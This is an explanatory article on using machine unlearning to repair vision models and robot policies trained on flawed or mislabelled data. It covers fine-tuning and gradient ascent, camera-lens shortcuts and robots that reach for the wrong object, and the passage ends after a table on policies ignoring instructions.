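# Unlearning flawed or mislabelled training examples in robot and vision systems

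## What it means to unlearn a fault

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen training examples no longer influence it, ideally with less computation than retraining it. Much of the interest in it comes from privacy law. European data protection rules give people a right to be forgotten, so a company that trained a model on someone's data may have to remove that data from the model. The same techniques can be used when part of the training data is wrong and nobody notices until the model is in use.

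In one hypothetical case, a company trains a vision model to sort parcels into sound and damaged. One of its cameras has a smeared lens and hangs over the returns desk, where most parcels are damaged, so smeared training pictures are usually labelled "damaged". The trained model then rejects sound parcels whenever a lens is dirty. In a second case, a robot arm has learned to fetch cups by training on demonstrations, which are recordings of a person steering the arm through the task. When asked for the blue cup, it takes the red one. In some of the demonstrations the person reached for the wrong cup, and in others the person reached for the right cup but someone attached the wrong instruction to the recording.

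The robot case resembles a real experiment. In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on 130 demonstrations of carrying a cup to a target. From thirty of them, the arm learned to let go in the wrong place, which knocked the target over.

### How the two systems learn

A vision model is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, written together as θ. Given a picture x, it outputs a probability for each possible label. A loss ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how badly that output fits the recorded label y. For any set S of examples, write

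L(θ; S) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; x, y), summed over the examples (x, y) in S,

where n is the size of the whole training set D. Training looks for weights that make L(θ; D) small. It does so by gradient descent: compute the direction in which the loss rises fastest, take a small step the opposite way, and repeat. Nothing in this procedure separates a true label from a mistaken one, or a dent in a parcel from a smear on the glass. If a pattern lowers the loss, training tends to strengthen it.

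A robot's policy is the function that chooses its next action from what it observes. Imitation learning trains the policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses nearly the same method as above, with the observation (camera images, joint positions, perhaps a written instruction) as x and the person's action as y. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes the usual version as minimising the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions, which means making those actions as probable as possible under the policy. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) starts from the premise that human teachers inevitably make mistakes, and plain behaviour cloning copies those mistakes too.

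The two systems differ once the robot moves, because its actions change what its camera records next. If the vision model misjudges one parcel, the next picture is unaffected. A small error by the robot can take the arm somewhere that no demonstration covers, where the policy is less accurate and errs again. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this mismatch between the demonstrations and what the robot encounters covariate shift. The errors that build up as a result are known as compounding errors.

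Suppose a policy errs on one step in a hundred, and a task takes 100 steps. If each error affected only its own step, the expected number of wrong steps per run would be one. If one error can spoil every step after it, the expected number can reach about 50, because the worst case grows with the square of the task's length. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives quadratic growth as the limit in discrete settings. Robot arms move continuously, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with task length, even when the physical system is stable. The standard remedy, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), is a procedure called DAgger. The robot runs its policy, an expert supplies the correct action for the situations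 the robot reached, and engineers add these examples to the data and train again.

When the cup-fetching robot starts to reach, the first few centimetres look much the same whichever cup is the goal. If the flawed demonstrations bias the policy slightly towards the red cup at that point, the arm drifts, and the camera view comes to resemble the frames in which people went on to grasp the red cup. Through this feedback, a fault in a short stretch can decide the whole run. In the flawed demonstrations of Li and colleagues, the wrong behaviour took up only 8.6% of the frames. For the same reason, a policy can match recorded actions closely and still fail at the task, as *Physical AI* points out for imitation learning in general.

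### What counts as unlearned

The forget set F contains the training examples to be removed, and the retain set R contains all the others. Training again on R alone gives the retrained reference, the model the company would have had if nobody had collected the examples in F. Most research on unlearning uses this model as the standard of comparison.

Exact unlearning means doing that retraining, or something that provably gives the same result. A scheme called SISA reduces the computation needed. Engineers save copies of the model during training, and to remove data they return to the last copy that predates it and retrain from there. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) uses this kind of retraining for a robot that learns from several people over time. The amount of computation saved depends on when the bad data came in. If the smeared pictures were in the training data from the start, retraining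 has to begin from an untrained model.

Approximate unlearning edits the trained weights directly, without guaranteeing that the result matches a model retrained from scratch. The two only have to be similar. Nearly all the practical interest is in this approach, since retraining a large model for every batch of bad labels takes a lot of compute. Claims of success for approximate methods also need the most checking.

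In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "corrective unlearning" for the repair of bad data, to distinguish it from unlearning for privacy, which has different aims. A privacy request usually concerns accurate but sensitive data. The person making the request wants no trace of the data to remain, and removing it tends to lower the model's accuracy. With the smeared pictures, a trace can remain as long as the model judges parcels properly, and accuracy should rise. Goel and colleagues therefore score a repair on the model's accuracy, measured against the true labels, on the kind of input the flaw affects, and on its accuracy on everything else. For the parcel model, the affected inputs are all pictures with a smear, including new ones.

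A method can achieve one of these aims without achieving another. Li and colleagues found that an edit can correct a robot's behaviour while the flawed demonstrations remain detectable in the policy. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that a language model can similarly appear to have forgotten information it still retains.

A model retrained without the identified examples is also a less reliable reference when the goal is to remove a fault. A privacy request specifies the data to delete, but an engineer looking for flawed examples will usually find only some of them, and retraining on data that still contains the others teaches the model the fault again. The engineer can, however, correct flawed data and keep it, which a deletion request rules out. For example, if a recording shows a good reach for the red cup and only the attached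 instruction is wrong, correcting the instruction makes the example useful.

### Fine-tuning and gradient ascent

The simplest edit is to go on training the existing model, using the retain set only:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ; R).

Here ∇L is the direction of steepest increase in the loss and η is the step size. This is ordinary fine-tuning. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) compare methods for corrupted image data in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* and say that fine-tuning relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned earlier when they train on something else.

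Fine-tuning on the retain set may change almost nothing. *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) shows this for linear regression with more weights than examples. Such a model fits all of its training data perfectly, including the retain set. Fine-tuning moves to the nearest weights that fit the retain set, but the model's weights already do, so they don't change and the loss on the forget set remains zero. Retraining from scratch gives different weights because the model never learns what was peculiar to the forget set.

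Real networks are more complicated, but the same thing happens in them. Ding and colleagues tried to make an image classifier forget one whole class of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A model retrained without the class got all of its pictures wrong, as it should, while the fine-tuned model got only 8.36% of them wrong. The smeared lens looks like a similar case, since clean pictures contain no smear and training on them does little to change the weights that respond to one.

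Fine-tuning has had mixed results on robots. Li and colleagues tested two policies, with 20 trials for each version of each. ACT, which was trained from scratch on the cup demonstrations, succeeded 5 times before any edit, 9 times after fine-tuning on the good demonstrations, and 20 times when retrained without the bad ones. The other policy, π0.5, is a vision-language-action model, a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Fine-tuning raised its successes from 2 to 18, compared with 19 for retraining. Li and colleagues ran the trials one policy after another, so drift in the equipment could explain part of these differences, but it is very unlikely to explain the jump from 2 to 18. Fine-tuning takes little compute and is sometimes enough, so any more sophisticated edit should have to outperform it.

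Gradient ascent works on the forget set instead, and flips the sign:

θ ← θ + η ∇L(θ; F).

Each step makes the model worse at reproducing the examples in F. On its own this can wreck the model, so engineers often combine it with ordinary training on the retain set. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) does this and limits the instability by taking smaller steps on the forget set than on the retain set. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, write the combined goal as minimising

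L(θ; R) − ρ L(θ; F), with ρ > 0.

Setting ρ to −1 gives the original training objective, and setting it to 0 gives retraining on the retain set. Any positive value goes beyond retraining, because ascent pushes the model away from the forget set instead of only leaving those examples out of training.

For linear regression, Zhao and colleagues derive exactly how far past it goes. With a single forgotten example their result reduces to

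gap = e · ρk / (1 − ρk),

where the gap is the difference between the edited model's prediction for that example and the retrained model's, e is the retrained model's prediction minus the recorded label, and k measures how distinctive the example is compared with the retained data. (The formula holds while ρk is below 1.) Suppose the recorded label is 10, wrongly, and the retrained model predicts 4. Then e is −6, and with k = 0.5 and ρ = 1 the edited model predicts −2. Ascent moved the prediction away from the bad label, which was right, and then carried on well beyond the sensible answer. Since the gap grows with e, the overshoot is largest where the retrained model disagrees most with the label, and that is what one expects of a mislabelled example.

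Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, found a similar problem in neural networks. They compared 100 edited image classifiers with 100 retrained ones and report that gradient ascent mostly either barely changed the model or badly damaged it. Adding training on the retain set did not reliably help. In a logistic regression example, combining the two left the model further from the retrained model than it had been before editing.

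Part of their explanation concerns forget sets drawn at random from correctly labelled data. A retrained model should do as well on such a set as on new pictures. By their bound, the chance of a difference of five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3% for 1,000 random examples. Lowering performance on those examples therefore moves the model away from the retrained one. This argument does not apply to mislabelled data, where the retrained model's predictions should differ from the recorded labels. Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point, and different examples seem to need different amounts of it, which is a problem for mislabelled data too.

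Ascent also does not teach the robot the correct action. On π0.5 it raised the robot's successes only from 2 to 8 in 20. Li and colleagues report that the unedited policy failed by toppling the target, whereas the edited policy failed by setting the cup down beside it.

### Use outside the laboratory

News and web searches in early December 2026 found no robot, vehicle or camera system in service that had been corrected by unlearning. The searches did not cover company sites, patents and regulators' orders one by one, so an unpublicised case may exist.

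The nearest example found was a software recall by Zoox, Amazon's self-driving subsidiary. *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the company recalled all its vehicles after one drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke on June 20. The vehicles needed no new hardware (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*). By July 15, all 105 had received an update meant to improve how they handle heavy smoke, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (2026, *一头扎进火灾现场 看见浓烟不会躲！亚马逊Zoox 105辆无人车集体召回打补丁*). The portal's account gives no sign that flawed training data caused the fault, or that Zoox removed any data to fix it.

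Companies that describe correcting a robot's behaviour tend to describe more teaching. Reimagine Robotics, for example, wants factory workers to show a robot a task, watch it try and correct it on the spot (Evertiq, *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’*, 2026). This is closer to DAgger than to unlearning, and it leaves the earlier bad examples in the data. Removing them may be hard once a vendor has pooled data from many customers. In *Who Owns What Robots Learn?* (2026), an article on industrial automation contracts, Stapp warns buyers that there is no straightforward way to measure or unlearn what one site contributed to a shared model.

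## How a defective camera becomes part of what a vision model learns

A smear on a lens alters every picture taken through it in much the same way, which makes it easy for a model to learn. Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, worked out what dirt does to a photograph so that they could reverse it. Dirt blocks part of the light from the scene, which darkens the picture, and it scatters light from elsewhere into the camera, which brightens it. For the pixel at position (x, y),

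I(x, y) = I₀(x, y) · a(x, y) + c · b(x, y).

Here I₀ is the brightness a clean lens would give, and I is the brightness the camera records. The fraction a, between 0 and 1, is the share of the scene's light that gets through at that point, b is the strength of the scattering there, and c is the total light reaching the lens from all directions.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and, at some pixel, a = 0.7, b = 0.15 and c = 0.8. The scattered light adds 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. The camera records white tape on a parcel, with a true brightness of 0.9, as 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.12 = 0.75. It records a dark tear, with a true brightness of 0.1, as 0.19. The tape appears darker and the tear brighter, and the difference between them shrinks from 0.8 to 0.56.

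a and b depend on the camera and its dirt, so they stay the same from one picture to the next, while c changes with the lighting. Because the dirt is far out of focus, it shows up as blurred patches. Fine detail in the scene remains visible at lower contrast, except where the dirt blocks all the light.

An engineer who still has the dirty camera can measure a and b by photographing a checkerboard in two or more positions, then solve the formula for I₀ to estimate the clean picture. In a simulation by Gu and colleagues, the recovered picture differed from the true one by 0.44% on average. Smeared training pictures may therefore be repairable, at least where enough light got through. Where little light got through, a is close to zero, so the correction divides by a very small number and magnifies any noise.

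### When the defect has nothing to do with the label

If smeared and clean pictures contain the same mix of labels, a smear doesn't help predict the label, so a model gains no accuracy by relying on it. But smears still leave the model less detail to learn from, and its accuracy may change when someone cleans the lens.

Chen and Chung (2025), in *A Data-Centric Perspective on the Influence of Image Data Quality*, measured how much accuracy a small image classifier loses when some of its training pictures are degraded. They trained it many times on 45,000 tiny computer-generated pictures in ten classes, degrading a different share each time, and tested it on undamaged ones. They describe no link between the damage and the classes. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent.

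| Share of training pictures degraded | Blurred | Darkened to 5% of normal brightness | Shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels and enlarged again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| 4% | 88.2 | 88.1 | 88.8 |
| 25% | 84.8 | 84.0 | 84.4 |
| 50% | 82.4 | 80.7 | 81.8 |
| 75% | 78.1 | 64.9 | 76.4 |
| 100% | 63.7 | 64.6 | 70.3 |

Ruining a quarter of the pictures lowered accuracy by only about four percentage points. The exact figures call for some caution because the pictures measured 32 × 32 pixels and a few results look odd. For example, doubling the brightness of 75% of the pictures gave an accuracy of 71.0%, while doubling it for all of them gave 82.8%.

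Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues (2019) came closer to a real dirty lens in *Let's Get Dirty*. They used a generative network to paint realistic soiling onto 10,000 pictures from car-mounted cameras, then trained one model on the clean versions and another on the soiled ones. Both models had to mark which parts of a picture show road, vehicles and so on. The score measures how well the marked regions overlap the true ones, with 100 as a perfect result.

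| Pictures | Model trained on | Score on clean pictures | Score on soiled pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-mounted fisheye cameras | Clean | 56.6 | 34.8 |
| Car-mounted fisheye cameras | Soiled | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| Cityscapes, a public set of street scenes | Clean | 38.1 | 26.6 |
| Cityscapes, a public set of street scenes | Soiled | 35.5 | 38.0 |

On the fisheye pictures, training on soiled versions lowered the score by 4.5 points when the lens was clean. Uřičář and colleagues attribute this to the soiled areas, which left the model less of each picture to learn from. The model trained on clean pictures lost 21.8 points when the lens was soiled. Cleaning the lens improved the soiled-trained model's score on the fisheye pictures but lowered it by 2.5 points on Cityscapes, so such a change can do some harm, though here it was small.

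In these results, models trained without smeared pictures did worst on soiled lenses, so retraining the parcel model without them could create the same weakness. The company wants the model to stop treating a smear as a sign of damage but still judge parcels through one. Training it on smeared pictures with a balanced mix of labels would help with both.

### When the defect predicts the label

In the parcel example, the smear is correlated with the label "damaged", so it can become a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task.

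Suppose that 80% of the parcels under the smeared camera are damaged, compared with 10% under the clean cameras. The odds of damage are then 4 to 1 with a smear and 1 to 9 without, a 36-fold difference. Suppose also that the smear is unrelated to how a parcel looks, both among damaged parcels and among sound ones. A model that fits these data perfectly will multiply its odds of damage by 36 whenever it detects a smear. A parcel that gets a 5% probability of damage under a clean lens will get about 65% under a smeared one.

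The 65% estimate is correct at the returns desk. But when a different lens gets dirty, above a belt where nearly all the parcels are sound, the model still multiplies by 36 and rejects good parcels.

An early example of such a shortcut came from a flaw in ordinary lenses. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) trained a network to predict the relative position of two patches from the same photograph. They hoped this would force the network to learn what objects look like, but on some photographs it learned to use colour fringes produced by the lens instead. Many lenses focus colours slightly differently, so one colour channel, usually green, comes out a little smaller than the others. The resulting fringes vary across the picture, so the network could locate a patch without recognising anything in it.

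To check this, Doersch and colleagues trained a network to guess the position of a single patch. It was not very accurate overall, but on the tenth of the photographs where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Removing the colour difference between green and magenta, a change people hardly notice, raised the error to 0.321. Conversely, *Dissecting Image Crops* (2020) reports that artificially shrinking the green channel a little made a similar network better at placing patches.

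### Camera traces in existing models

Many vision systems are built around an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers often use a pretrained encoder without changing its weights, so any sensitivity it has to the camera passes into the systems they build. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for this sensitivity in 47 encoders. Some were trained with class labels, some by matching images with captions, as CLIP was, and some on images alone.

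Ramos and colleagues mainly used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict some detail of how a picture was produced from its embedding alone. If a probe beats chance, the embedding must contain that information. To test for traces of compression, they saved each training picture at one of six fairly high-quality JPEG settings, chosen at random so that the picture's content gave no clue to the setting. With the best caption-trained encoders, the probe identified the setting more than 80% of the time, compared with about 17% by chance. Encoders trained on pictures alone generally retained the least of this information.

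Camera type is harder to test because people photograph different things with different cameras. A probe might identify a long lens from the subject, such as a distant bird, rather than from traces left by the camera. Ramos and colleagues therefore masked the central 90% of each picture, which reduced the encoders' object recognition to near chance. They also ensured that no photographer's pictures appeared in both the training and test sets. With most caption-trained encoders, the probe could still distinguish smartphones from other cameras more than 70% of the time using only the remaining border, compared with 50% by guessing.

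The supplement to *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) reports that the probes did even better when less of the picture was masked. This suggests that subject matter and camera settings are correlated in ordinary photographs, as they must be for a model to use one as a shortcut to the other.

Information in an embedding does harm only if it affects the answer. Ramos and colleagues tested whether it does by classifying each test picture according to the labelled pictures with the most similar embeddings. When all the labelled pictures had a different compression setting from the test picture, accuracy typically fell only slightly. For some encoders, accuracy changed much more when the setting depended on the class. It rose when only pictures of the correct class shared the test picture's setting, and fell when only pictures of the other classes did.

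In one of the most affected encoders, four of a picture's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the right class when every picture had the same compression. That number rose to eight when compression agreed with the class and fell to two when it disagreed. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that these arrangements are extreme, though individual pictures could meet similar conditions in practice.

They also photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Each encoder was given one photograph and had to find its partner in a collection. Every encoder did worse when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. An otherwise almost perfect encoder could fall below 85%, because it sometimes ranked a photograph of a different object taken with the same type of camera above one of the same object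 taken with the other type.

### Testing the cause by experiment

Ramos and colleagues could not determine where this sensitivity comes from, because many training sets are private and retraining large encoders is expensive. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) proposed that the sensitivity comes from correlations between camera traces and labels, and tested this by creating such correlations.

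They started with ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and assigned each class one of 22 JPEG settings. They saved each picture at its class's setting with probability p and at a random setting otherwise. The setting carries no information about the class at p = 0%, and narrows the choice from 1,000 classes to about 45 at p = 100%. They trained ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, from scratch for each of seven values of p.

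At p = 0, a probe could barely distinguish the compression settings. It did better on a model trained on the original ImageNet, which suggests that the original data already contain a weak correlation. As p rose, the compression setting became easier to predict from the embedding, and compression interfered more with classification. The photographs and training method stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the correlation causes the sensitivity. Stojnić and colleagues found the same pattern in two models of a different design, and again when they used resizing instead of compression.

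Weak correlations caused no noticeable loss of accuracy on the original test pictures, but strong ones caused a growing loss. But when the test pictures had the same class-by-class compression as the training pictures, accuracy rose as the correlation got stronger. A company that tests its parcel model on more pictures from the same cameras would be misled in the same way, because the shortcut would raise the score. The fault would appear only when the smear turned up somewhere else.

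In a variation, Stojnić and colleagues made compression correlate perfectly with the label in some classes and not at all in the others. This seemed to affect the model more than a partial correlation in every class. By analogy, smeared pictures from a bad lens may do more harm when they all come from a line that handles only one kind of product than when the same number are spread over many kinds.

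ResNet50 processes a picture in five successive blocks, and Stojnić and colleagues ran a probe after each one. In every model, the probe could easily identify the compression setting after two blocks, and more easily after the third. In the later blocks, this information faded in the model trained on the original ImageNet but kept getting clearer in the model trained with a strong correlation. An edit may therefore not need to remove a model's ability to detect a smear if it can stop the later blocks from using it.

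Unlike compression, camera settings can't be changed after a picture is taken, so Stojnić and colleagues studied them by selecting photographs. They used about 40 million captioned web pictures from a version of the public LAION collection that retained camera settings. The captions fell into 6,238 topics. Football pictures, for example, tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

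They assembled three training sets of 6.4 million each from these pictures. The association between topic and camera settings, measured by Cramér's V from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match), was 0.396 in the first set, 0.255 in the second, an ordinary random sample, and 0.166 in the third. Camera and processing traces consistently interfered more with encoders trained on the first set, and tended to interfere less with those trained on the third. Encoders trained on the third set also recognised content best. The linear probe results were less conclusive. This evidence is somewhat weaker than that from the compression experiment because the three sets contain different photographs, but the correlations resemble those that arise naturally.

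Sensitivity also spread from one trace to others. Models trained on images whose compression correlated with their class became more sensitive to resizing, camera maker and lens aperture, although none of these had been correlated with class. Remedies aimed at compression also reduced sensitivity to other traces. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the models learn to rely on low-level traces in general.

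If this carries over to the parcel model, cleaning the lens at the returns desk may not be enough. That camera also has its own sensor, compression and lighting, which all appeared with the label "damaged" in the training data, and the model may have learned several of them together.

Training on computer-generated pictures may not avoid the problem either. Stojnić and colleagues trained a model on pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, all compressed the same way. A probe on this model picked the correct JPEG setting out of six 29.9% of the time and the correct size out of three 61.6% of the time, about as often as a probe on a model trained on real photographs. The generator may have reproduced traces from the photographs it learned from.

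### From compression to a damaged lens

Like a smear, compression puts a similar mark on a whole group of pictures, whatever they show, and this is the similarity that matters most for a shortcut. Compression changes fine detail all over a picture, while a smear is smooth, stays in one place and is often visible to people. A patch that always covers the same pixels should be at least as easy for a network to detect as compression, although Stojnić and colleagues did not test one. A smear also hides part of the scene, which leaves the model with less real evidence to use instead of the shortcut. Some remedies for compression may not work against a smear. For example, blurring training pictures weakens fine traces of compression, but a smooth smear would survive it.

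Camera type is closer to the optics, but it covers the sensor and the camera's software as well as the lens, so the photo pairs can't show how much of the effect comes from the lens. The colour fringes in the work of Doersch and colleagues are better evidence of the lens's effect because the lens produces them.

The strength of the correlation also matters. In the original ImageNet-1k, compression is only weakly associated with class (Cramér's V of 0.047). Stojnić and colleagues report that a ResNet50 trained on it is 2.7 percentage points more accurate when compression agrees with the class than when it disagrees. If the smeared camera in the parcel example takes one picture in ten, the figures above imply a Cramér's V of about 0.56. The comparison is rough because one dataset has 1,000 classes and the other has two, but a single badly placed camera could plausibly create a much stronger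 shortcut than those found in general photo collections.

Doctors photograph skin lesions through a dermatoscope, a magnifier pressed against the skin. Its round lens can leave the corners of the picture dark, as Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues explain in *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal*. According to a summary by the science publisher JoVE, large dark corners significantly reduced the specificity of networks that classify lesions, so the networks raised more false alarms about harmless ones. This resembles a parcel model rejecting sound parcels, but it doesn't establish that the networks had learned to treat dark corners as a sign of cancer. They could also have made these errors because the pictures were unfamiliar.

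*Dark Corner on Skin Lesion Image Dataset* (2022) reports dark corners in 2,631 of 9,810 images. Removing the corners only marginally changed how well networks distinguished melanoma from other lesions, though it helped shift the networks' activity towards the lesion. A visible defect in over a quarter of the data may therefore have little effect on accuracy, which fits the results for defects that aren't correlated with the labels.

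Engineers now have the tools for a more direct experiment. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds simulated dirt, water blur and scratches to pictures from driving cameras. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026) simulates soiled and cracked lenses for robots that map their surroundings, and keeps the dirt in the same place from frame to frame, as on a real lens. Both are used to test how well systems perform on bad pictures, but researchers could also use them to soil the training pictures of selected classes, vary the correlation as Stojnić and colleagues did, and measure how much a model comes to rely on a smear.

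*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) examines robot policies trained on large datasets assembled from many smaller ones. It finds that policies learn shortcuts when the smaller datasets each have little variety and differ greatly from one another. A camera defect could easily become one of these shortcuts. If one laboratory records only one task, always through the same scratched lens, the scratch predicts the task, and a policy could learn to choose its actions partly by the scratch.

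## How a robot learns to prefer the wrong object

A robot can learn a fault from a misleading cue caused by a scratched lens, or directly from demonstrations of the wrong movement. The harm from these demonstrations depends a lot on whether their errors are consistent.

### Random and consistent errors

In the cup experiment of Li and colleagues, 30 of the 130 demonstrations released the cup in the wrong place. Suppose, for illustration, that all 30 released it 6 cm to the left of the target, that the other 100 released it exactly on target, and that nothing in the picture distinguishes the two groups beforehand. A policy that minimises the squared difference between its own action and the recorded one learns the average action for each observation. Here the average is

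(100 × 0 + 30 × 6) / 130 ≈ 1.4 cm to the left.

Suppose the 30 people were merely careless and typically missed by 6 cm, as often to the right as to the left. Their errors mostly cancel, leaving the average about 0.25 cm off. With ten times as many demonstrations of both kinds, this error shrinks to about 0.08 cm, while the consistent error still shifts the average by 1.4 cm. Bedi (2026) makes the same point in *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* about a gripper that opens too early, noting that more data doesn't average out a wrong action that always occurs at the same stage of the task.

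Some policies, such as ACT, tend towards the median of the demonstrations instead of the average. ACT does this because it minimises the absolute difference rather than the squared one. In the example, the median is exactly on target because most of the demonstrations are, yet the real ACT succeeded in only 5 of 20 trials. The drift described earlier is a likely reason. Once the arm is slightly too far left, most of the similar recordings may be flawed, in which case the median is the wrong release.

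Other policies, such as diffusion and flow-matching policies, can represent several distinct behaviours. They start from random noise and turn it into an action in small steps, so one observation can lead to different actions. *Physical AI* gives the example of grasping a cup by its handle or its rim, where the average of two good grasps may be a bad one. If such a policy reproduced the cup demonstrations perfectly, it would release the cup on target in 77% of runs and 6 cm to the left in 23%. Whether this beats averaging depends on the task, because the averaging policy always succeeds if the target allows an error of 2 cm but always fails if it allows only 1 cm.

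In practice these policies may not reproduce each behaviour as often as it appears in their demonstrations. π0.5, which uses flow matching, failed in 18 of 20 trials although only 23% of its demonstrations were flawed. In 17 of those failures the arm swayed and knocked the target over. Chew Chia (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, cites earlier findings that diffusion policies trained on sparse data memorise one action per observation. Incidental details, such as where the cup starts, could then determine which behaviour appears. Li and colleagues found that the fault depended on the starting position, though they ran only one trial per position.

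If a blue cup and a red cup stand 20 cm apart and 30 of 130 demonstrations go to the red one, a policy that averages them aims 4.6 cm from the blue cup, towards the red one, and probably grasps neither properly. According to *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), it may also settle on the more common behaviour, which here is reaching for the blue cup. So when a robot grasps the wrong cup cleanly, it has probably learned that reach as a separate behaviour, and something in the picture or the instruction is selecting it.

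### Wrong labels and wrong demonstrations

A wrong label and a wrong reach produce the same kind of training example, in which a picture and the words "blue cup" are paired with a reach for the red cup. You can't find out which mistake someone made by testing the trained policy, though you might from notes on the operator's task. Changing the instruction to "red cup" fixes the example in either case, but it doesn't fix an example in which the cup was released in the wrong place.

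*VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) motivates unlearning with the example of a robot that grasps the red cup when asked for the blue one. However, nobody seems to have mislabelled a known share of a robot's instructions and measured the effect. The closest experiment is a simulation by Li and colleagues in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a goal. They mirrored 80 of the 286 recordings, so that those 80 showed the block going to the mirror image of the goal. Diffusion policies trained on all the recordings succeeded 14.8 percentage points less often than policies trained on only the 206 clean ones, and every policy trained with mirrored data did worse than every policy trained without it.

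A robot can also misread a correct instruction. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) tested the language models inside several robot policies on ten goals. Given only text, one model correctly interpreted eight of the goals in one wording, but only four when the instruction named the reference object first.

### Correct demonstrations that teach the wrong cue

A robot can learn to prefer the wrong object even if nobody makes a mistake. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a policy that learns to drive from pictures that include a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy learns to brake when the light is on. This fits the recordings almost perfectly but is useless on the road, because the light is an effect of braking. With the dashboard hidden, the policy has to watch for pedestrians and drives better.

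To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues gave policies the previous action as an extra input in several simple control tasks and video games. In the game Pong, this made the policy better at predicting actions in unseen recordings but worse at playing. They also cite a driving simulation that compared a policy that could see the car's past positions with one that couldn't. The first predicted the recorded actions better, but drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. Testing a policy on held-out demonstrations can therefore miss the fault, for the same reason that testing the parcel model on pictures from the same cameras would.

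*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studied a common form of causal confusion, in which a policy simply repeats its last action. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), causal confusion remains unsolved. Each form has needed its own fix, and the general remedy, asking an expert for corrections as in DAgger, takes a lot of the expert's time.

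For a robot that fetches things, an object's usual place is an obvious cue of this kind. If the blue cup stood on the left in every demonstration, reaching left and reaching for the blue cup fit the data equally well. As with a consistent error, more data of the same kind doesn't help. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 25% to 100% of the demonstrations in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks. However much data they used, the success rate was at least 34 percentage points lower after they swapped objects or changed the instruction than on the familiar tasks.

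Different data helps. In tests on a real arm, Chen and colleagues compared two sets of 400 demonstrations, one of which paired the same instruction with layouts that required different movements. Together with a change in the training procedure, using this set raised successes at unfamiliar positions from 3 to 35 out of 40. This kind of fault is hard to fix by unlearning because every original demonstration was correct, so there is no flawed example to forget.

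The camera's viewpoint can also be a cue. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues trained π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on a real arm with two cameras. In the training data, one object appeared only through the first camera and another only through the second. When they asked for the second object through the first camera, the robot went for the first object. After they added demonstrations of a third object through both cameras, success on the unfamiliar combinations of object and camera rose from 0.2 to 0.75. People watching the robot also scored how much it relied on the viewpoint, and that score fell from 0.6 to 0.

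The evidence on colour is weaker. Chen and colleagues found that changing an object's appearance harmed performance less than swapping its position with another object's. But a policy that moves to a familiar place would pass the appearance test whatever it had learned about colour, because the same movement still reaches the object.

### When the picture outweighs the instruction

If each scene in the training data appears with only one task, a policy can infer the task from the scene without using the instruction. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction from three vision-language-action models and measured how often the models still succeeded. Each target in the LIBERO-Object tasks has its own arrangement of surrounding objects, whereas ten tasks share one scene in LIBERO-Goal. The table gives success rates in per cent.

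| Policy | LIBERO-Object, with instruction | LIBERO-Object, without | LIBERO-Goal, with instruction | LIBERO-Goal, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.4 | 98.2 | 97.9 | 10.0 |
| π0 | 98.8 | 26.8 | 95.8 | 3.4 |
| π0.5 | 98.2 | 56.6 | 98.0 | 10.2 |

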